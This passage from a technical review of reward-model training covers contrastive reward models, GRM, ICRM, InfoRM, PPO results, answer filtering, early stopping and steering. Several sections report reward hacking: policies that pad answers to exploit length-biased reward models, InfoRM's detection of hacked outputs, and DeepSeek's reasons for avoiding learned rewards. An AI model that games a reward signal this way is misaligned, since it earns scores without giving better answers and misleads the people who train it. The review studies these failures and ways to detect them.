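where α sets the balance. The simplest version of the second loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred completion. Hidden states that served only the reward score would do badly on it. Yang and colleagues also derived this kind of loss from a contest in which the reward model must hold up against a policy that seeks high scores while staying close to a reference model. The derivation motivates the method, but the version they trained relaxes the relationship it requires between the reward and the policy.

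The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 preference pairs. Adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, an out-of-distribution test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An ensemble of three reward models, which takes more compute to train, reached 72.2%. The standard model reached only 73.4% with 400,000 pairs, so adding the loss improved accuracy more than using ten times the data. On pairs from the same source as the training data, the gain with 40,000 pairs was smaller, from 68.8% to 71.5%.

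The contrastive method showed roughly the opposite pattern, with a larger average gain on the two in-distribution sets than on the other five. That would make sense if GRM mainly protects general features and the contrastive loss mainly sharpens the distinction in its training data. But the low starting score on MATH also left more room for improvement, and the two projects used different tasks and measures.

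### Linking the scores of neighbouring prefixes

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, had nearly the same aim as Nath and colleagues, to get information about partial answers from labels on whole ones. Their method, ICRM, relies on a simple relationship. If the reward of a partial answer is its chance of ending well, it must equal the average reward over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

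reward(prefix) = sum over next tokens of p(token) × reward(prefix + token)

Suppose adding a certain token gives a reward of 0.8 and the alternatives average 0.2. If the token has a probability of 0.95, the prefix before it has a reward of 0.77, close to 0.8. If the probability is only 0.3, the prefix has a reward of 0.38. A predictable token should therefore change the reward very little, while a surprising one may change it a lot.

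ICRM turns this into a training loss using probabilities from a second language model. It labels every prefix of a preferred answer "good" and every prefix of a dispreferred answer "bad". It weights each prefix's contribution to the loss by the probability of the token separating it from its neighbour, and by how strongly the neighbour's score already supports the label. This loss uses every token in an answer, whereas the contrastive loss samples a few.

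Zhou and colleagues added their loss to GRM. With Gemma and 40,000 pairs, the RewardBench average rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. The 73.0% came from their own rerun of GRM in another codebase. Yang and colleagues had reported 69.5%, so the rerun alone raised the baseline by 3.5 points, more than the 2.8 points gained from the new loss. With Llama 3 8B, adding the loss raised the average only from 86.3% to 86.8%.

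A further experiment gives better evidence that ICRM's intermediate scores are informative. Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of the last tokens, with less weight on earlier ones, instead of using only the final token's score. When each step back reduced the weight by 10%, so that roughly the last ten tokens mattered, GRM's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 76.0%, while ICRM's stayed at about 87%. When each step back halved the weight, ICRM's accuracy rose to 89.1%, partly because its accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 89.7% to 95.0%.

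### Compressing the hidden state

InfoRM, a method by Miao and colleagues, aims to remove information instead of adding it. A reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers, and then score longer answers higher even when they are no better. The policy can exploit this by padding its text, which is an example of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

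InfoRM places a bottleneck between the language model and the score. For each answer, the model outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, draws a random vector from it and calculates the score from that vector. Training combines the preference loss with a penalty for distributions that differ from a fixed standard one. Retaining more detail about the answer moves the distribution further from the standard one and raises the penalty, so training favors keeping only details that help predict people's choices.

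With Llama 3 8B, InfoRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.9% to 71.2%. Across the four language models that Miao and colleagues tried, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs, which resembled the training data, hardly changed.

They also used the compressed vectors to detect reward hacking. They compared answers that GPT-4 had flagged as overcautious, off-target or padded with answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. The flagged answers lay far from the others in Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation against the normal variation in that direction. If ordinary answers vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a deviation of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. A rising share of such outliers during training is a warning sign of reward hacking.

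Cosine distance failed at the same task, with values near zero for both ordinary and hacked answers. The Q-value of Nath and colleagues is also based on a cosine. Their reward model's hidden states have a different structure, so the Q-value may not fail in the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume that a high Q-value rules out reward hacking. Miao and colleagues also found that outliers in a standard reward model's hidden states did not reliably indicate hacking.

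### Why the methods cannot be ranked

Two papers from 2026 use the policy's hidden states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds them into the reward model so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *CLIPO* adds a contrastive head to the policy, which pulls good solutions together and pushes weaker ones away.

There is no known direct comparison between any of these methods and the contrastive reward model. GRM predates the contrastive reward model, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues cite Nath and colleagues. Comparing the reported gains isn't a reliable substitute, because the training data can affect scores far more than the method does. On RewardBench, the standard Llama 3 8B model of Miao and colleagues scored 68.9%, while the Llama 3 8B version of GRM that Zhou and colleagues trained on other data scored 86.3%. That 17-point gap is several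 times larger than any RewardBench gain that ICRM or InfoRM achieved over its own baseline.

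## Using the trained model: reinforcement learning, filtering and steering

Nath and colleagues tried using the contrastive reward model to train a policy, discard weak answers before a majority vote, and steer a chatbot's replies. They used the model's ordinary scores for training, and similarity to a goal state for filtering and steering.

### Training a policy

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, a reward model scores them, and small updates make answers that score higher than expected more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, making preferred completions more likely relative to dispreferred ones.

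Nath and colleagues ran PPO on the CodeLlama base model with each reward model, keeping the other settings the same. Training used each of 49,815 problems once. A quarter of the problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest from MathQA, another large collection of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, and the figures for the trained policies are averages over four runs.

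| Test set | Base model | DPO | PPO, standard | PPO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| Asdiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| mawps | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| svamp | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward model produced the better policy on every set, with an average lead of 1.7 points, weighted toward larger sets. The 95% confidence intervals of the two PPO policies don't overlap on any set. But the four runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of PPO's value model, which estimates the expected reward, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result would change with a retrained reward model.

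Compared with the base model, PPO with the standard reward model improved the policy on GSM8K, made no difference on MATH, and made it worse on Asdiv, mawps and svamp. On mawps, the policy trained with the contrastive reward model solved practically the same share of problems as the base model, so its two-point lead over the standard one comes entirely from avoiding that loss.

DPO nearly tied with the contrastive model on GSM8K and MATH but did worse than the base model on the other five benchmarks. Nath and colleagues point to earlier research in which DPO performed poorly on unfamiliar problems. The training data may also have contributed, because DPO needs preference pairs, which they had built only from GSM8K and MATH, while PPO could also use the MathQA problems.

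PPO gains were smaller than the gains in AUROC. Nath and colleagues suggest this is because the reward models learned from Mixtral's solutions and not the policy's own, and they propose retraining the reward model on the policy's answers as it improves. They leave feeding the Q-values into reinforcement learning to future work, though this seems to be the natural next step for the Q-value idea. Their PPO runs therefore test whether the contrastive loss improves the final score, but do not test whether a signal at every token helps with credit assignment.

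### A longer run and reward hacking

To see whether a policy would exploit the high scores that unfinished text can get, Nath and colleagues continued PPO for five passes through the problems, once with each reward model. Gaming the scores should have raised reward while lowering accuracy, but accuracy held up. With the contrastive model, it rose from 80.2% after the first pass to 81.1% after the fifth on GSM8K, and from 45.9% to 46.5% on MATH. Nath and colleagues saw no reward hacking and attribute this to the low learning rate, which limits how much the policy can change.

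The contrastive model stayed ahead on all seven sets, though its lead shrank on most of them. The lead fell from 2.3 points to 1.3 on MATH and from 3.1 to 0.5 on svamp. The average lead, excluding the tiny algebra222 set, fell from about 1.7 points to 1.0, so part of the early advantage may have been faster learning. This reading is tentative because there was only one run per reward model.

The test was also mild. Five passes amount to about 250,000 attempts if the policy answered each problem once per pass, while the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 10,400 steps of 512 answers, or about 5.3 million. Half-finished mathematics solutions are also easy to catch because they have no final answer, a check that isn't available for the creative writing that worried Nath and colleagues.

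### Rewards from checking the answer

In mathematics, a policy can learn without a learned reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one and reward a match. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because policies exploited them in large-scale training, and because retraining them was complicated and took a lot of computation. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

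DeepSeek reserved learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the same split between programmatic checks and reward models. Checking works for easily verified mathematics and code, but not for tasks that are hard to verify.

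Nath and colleagues used an answer-checking program to decide which solutions counted as preferred, but they did not try the program itself as the reward. So their experiments can't show whether the contrastive model is a better reward for training in mathematics than the program.

A check on the final answer gives no credit for good intermediate steps, but a contrastive critic might. *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, by three Princeton students, Shah, Wang and Yan, tested this on countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 8 from 3, 5, 2 and 6 with (6 − 2) × (5 − 3).

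The students' first critic was a small language model that read the text of each attempt, but it was slow and learned little. They replaced it with a network of under a million parameters that took only the numbers as input. Because these included the four starting numbers, the network learned the shortcut of judging whether those could produce the goal, which they always can in a valid puzzle. The students then hid the starting numbers and used the final target as the goal, so the critic had to judge whether the numbers still available could reach it.

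Adding this critic's rewards to the answer check lowered the success rate of Qwen 2.5-7B from about 80% to 70% and that of Llama 3.1-8B from about 75% to 63%, although Llama did slightly better in the first half of training. When a brute-force search replaced the learned critic and rewarded only moves that kept the target reachable, Qwen reached 90%. Intermediate rewards can therefore help on this puzzle, but only if they are accurate enough. Shah and colleagues suspect that a noisy critic helps a weak policy but hinders a strong one.

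The Princeton result is not a failed replication of the Scale AI work, because the methods differ. The Princeton critic was a separate network for one puzzle, while Scale AI's contrastive reward model is a 7-billion-parameter language model. The critic learned from computer-generated search traces, with negatives from other puzzles in the batch, and never compared a good answer with a bad answer to the same prompt. The students also used the critic's output during the answer, which Nath and colleagues did not do in PPO. The Princeton result is a reason to expect that noisy Q-values could do harm if PPO used them this way.

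### Discarding weak answers before a vote

For filtering, Nath and colleagues used the same goal state as in their other mathematics experiments, the average final hidden state of the preferred completions. They computed the Q-value at every token of the 50 sampled answers to each GSM8K and MATH problem. They discarded any answer that had a token with a Q-value below zero, then took a majority vote among the remaining answers.

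| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, vote among all 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy, vote after filtering | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Share of answers correct, before filtering | 74.9% | 40.2% |
| Share of answers correct, after filtering | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Answers discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved | 25.5% | 55.6% |

The filter also discarded correct answers. On GSM8K it removed 35.9% of all answers when only 25.1% were wrong, so at least 10.8% of all answers were correct but discarded. That is one in seven of the correct answers, and the same calculation gives the same fraction for MATH. These are minimums because the filter also let some wrong answers through. Voting can still work despite these losses as long as the filter removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

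In the ranking test, a vote among the five answers with the highest reward scores did just as well. But that method needs all 50 complete answers, whereas a Q-value filter could in principle stop a bad answer partway through.

The filter is fairly robust to how the goal state is built. Nath and colleagues built it from samples of 1 to 30,000 preferred completions and found that larger samples let the filter discard more answers while leaving a similar share of correct ones. Building it wholly or partly from dispreferred completions made the results worse. Using a random token from each completion instead of the last one lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%, still above the unfiltered vote, and barely affected accuracy on GSM8K.

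### Does the Q-value fall at the mistake?

One problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 per dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 per dozen. The correct total is $204 + $160 + $330 = $694. In the fifth line of its program, the base model multiplied the price per dozen by 12, as if $68 were the price of one donut, which gives $816 for donuts that cost $204. Scale AI highlights this example because the Q-value quickly turns negative at that line.

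In another problem, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. Jazz students are therefore 25% of 80%, or 20% of the class, which leaves 60% for hip-hop. The base model incorrectly added 20% and 25%, and the Q-value shifted at that step.

Nath and colleagues also show two noisy cases, one about hurdlers and one about a driver who turns back for something he forgot, in which the Q-values don't single out the error. They do not count how often a drop in Q-value coincides with a mistake, so the donut example shows that the Q-value can locate an error, but not that it usually does.

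The token savings suggest that the filter may drop many answers too early to be reacting to a specific error. On MATH, it discarded 65.6% of answers and saved 55.6% of tokens. If discarded answers were about as long as the others, the first negative Q-value came on average after only 15% of the text, when the model has usually written little that could be wrong. The same estimate for GSM8K is 29%.

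### What stopping early would save

The token saving of "up to 55%" in the paper's abstract is for MATH, and the saving on GSM8K was less than half as large. Nath and colleagues calculated both savings from finished answers by counting the tokens after the first negative Q-value. They did not stop any answer while the base model was writing it.

The figures also leave out the computation used by the reward model, which is as large as the model writing the answers. If the reward model needs as much computation to read a token as the other model needs to write one, filtering on MATH would take 44.4% of the original computation for writing and the same again for scoring, a total of 89% and a saving of 11%. On GSM8K, the total would be 149% of the computation for an ordinary vote. The delay could be smaller than these numbers imply, since a model can score existing text faster than it can write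 new text, but the overall saving would still be smaller than reported.

Later methods avoid this cost by using signals that the writing model produces anyway, an advantage that *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) also stresses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's confidence in its next token:

confidence = −(1/k) × sum of the log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens

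Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.31, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. DeepConf averages this confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each problem, it first has the model write 16 full answers and uses them to set a threshold. It then abandons any new answer whose confidence falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once the finished answers largely agree.

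The stricter version of DeepConf raised accuracy on the 2025 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics competition, from 69.8% to 77.6% while using 64% fewer tokens. This test used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and up to 512 answers per problem. Some of the saving came from sampling fewer answers rather than cutting them short. The method can fail when the model is confident in wrong answers. In a test on finished answers from the same competition, keeping only the most confident tenth lowered the accuracy of the larger GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%.

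*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to the Scale AI filter. The method, STEP, takes the writing model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step and passes it to a small two-layer network, which estimates the chance that the answer will be correct. They trained this network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers, labeling each step by whether the whole answer was correct. When the processor's memory fills up, STEP drops the answer with the lowest average score. Averaging makes it less sensitive to one noisy value than a rule that discards an answer after a single bad token.

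Liang and colleagues also measured time, which doesn't always track token counts. On HMMT problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 answers from the same DeepSeek model, majority voting reached 62.9% and took 2,891 seconds per problem. DeepConf reached 64.2% in 1,666 seconds, and STEP reached 66.3% in 1,061 seconds, despite generating slightly more tokens than DeepConf. Much of the waiting in majority voting came from answers queuing for memory, and STEP removes that queue.

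Stopping early can also sharply reduce accuracy. *MARS* (2026) describes a method that ends sampling as soon as the unfinished attempts agree on a provisional answer. On HMMT, this method cut accuracy from 70% to 35%, because early majorities were often wrong and sampling ended before they could change.

### Steering a chatbot

The steering experiments replace the average correct solution with a prototype, the average hidden state of a few replies that have the desired qualities. Nath and colleagues took 20 examples from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated replies for qualities including helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. They computed the hidden states with the contrastive reward model they had trained on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data.

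Llama 3 8B then wrote replies by guided decoding. It proposed several continuations, or beams, of up to 52 tokens each, and a search kept the best ones and extended them. Leaving aside a weighting constant, the score of a beam is

beam score = product over its segments of (probability of the segment × similarity to the prototype)

A continuation with a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.15. Another with a probability of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.21, so the search ranks it higher even though Llama assigns it a lower probability.

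For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the same examples used for the prototype and ran guided decoding with that model's confidence instead of the similarity. GPT-4 judged which of the two replies was better on each quality for about 1,790 prompts.

| Quality | Prototype wins | Fine-tuned model wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6 |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% | 12.2 |
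| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% | 16.5 |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% | 21.6 |

The abstract's claims that steering "improves helpfulness by 9.6%" and complexity by 21.6% refer to these gaps, not to how much more helpful or complex the replies became on any scale. Two equally good systems would each win half the comparisons, and the prototype won 54.8% on helpfulness. With this many prompts, even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

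The abstract also describes steering "towards complex generations", which suggests a separate goal for each quality. According to the main text, all four results come from one prototype, built from examples that rated highly on every quality. The experiment therefore shows a general push towards one kind of reply, but not that a user could increase complexity without changing the other qualities.

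The comparison model may have been easy to beat, because Llama 3 already had extensive chatbot training and further training on a handful of examples could make it worse. Nath and colleagues report no comparison with the original Llama. Their sample replies also suggest that GPT-4 may have favored length and detail. Asked about the difference between a pound and an ounce, the fine-tuned model wrongly answered that an ounce measures volume. The steered reply gave both weights in metric units but then called the pound a metric unit. Nath and colleagues describe this reply as correct, with some unnecessary information.

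Neither the filtering nor the steering experiment included a control using the standard reward model's hidden states, so they don't show whether the contrastive loss was responsible for the results. Ordinary hidden states can also be informative. STEP gets a useful signal from models trained without any such loss. Liang and colleagues also cite CLUE, which judges an answer by whether its hidden states lie closer to the average of past successes or of past failures. A fair control would need its own cut-off, since standard training doesn't make zero a natural boundary between good and bad answers.

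### Goals written for the situation

A single average has to represent success on every problem. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) instead has a language model write new goals for each situation in tasks with many turns, such as persuading someone to donate to charity. Before acting, GPT-4 states its plan, and a language model describes two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. A small critic estimates the probability of each outcome. GPT-4 then reads the outcomes and probabilities and can revise its plan.

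In one conversation, a potential donor said that donations were a waste of money, and GPT-4 planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The critic estimated a 0.11 probability that the donor would become interested and a 0.58 probability that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 then revised its plan to offer financial reports and outside endorsements instead.

The critic is a two-layer network. Its inputs are embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from summaries of the conversation, the plan and the goal. Like the robotics methods, it learns from recorded attempts by treating later states as goals. But it uses conventional Q-learning, with a reward for reaching the goal, instead of a contrastive loss. Its output therefore estimates a probability, which is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity.

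Hong and colleagues tested the system on online shopping, the deception game Avalon, and a persuasion task in which GPT-3.5 played the donor. They also removed the goals, so the critic gave only one number for the chance of overall success.

| Method | Shopping, success | Avalon, games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reasoning prompts only | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Critic without goals | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
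| Full system | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

GPT-4 could make almost no use of a single number, but it could respond to named outcomes with probabilities. A Q-value measured against an average solution is also a single number. A program can use it to discard an answer, but it doesn't describe what is likely to go wrong. To provide the richer feedback, however, Hong and colleagues had to train a new critic for each task, and the critic can only assess outcomes that the language model proposes.
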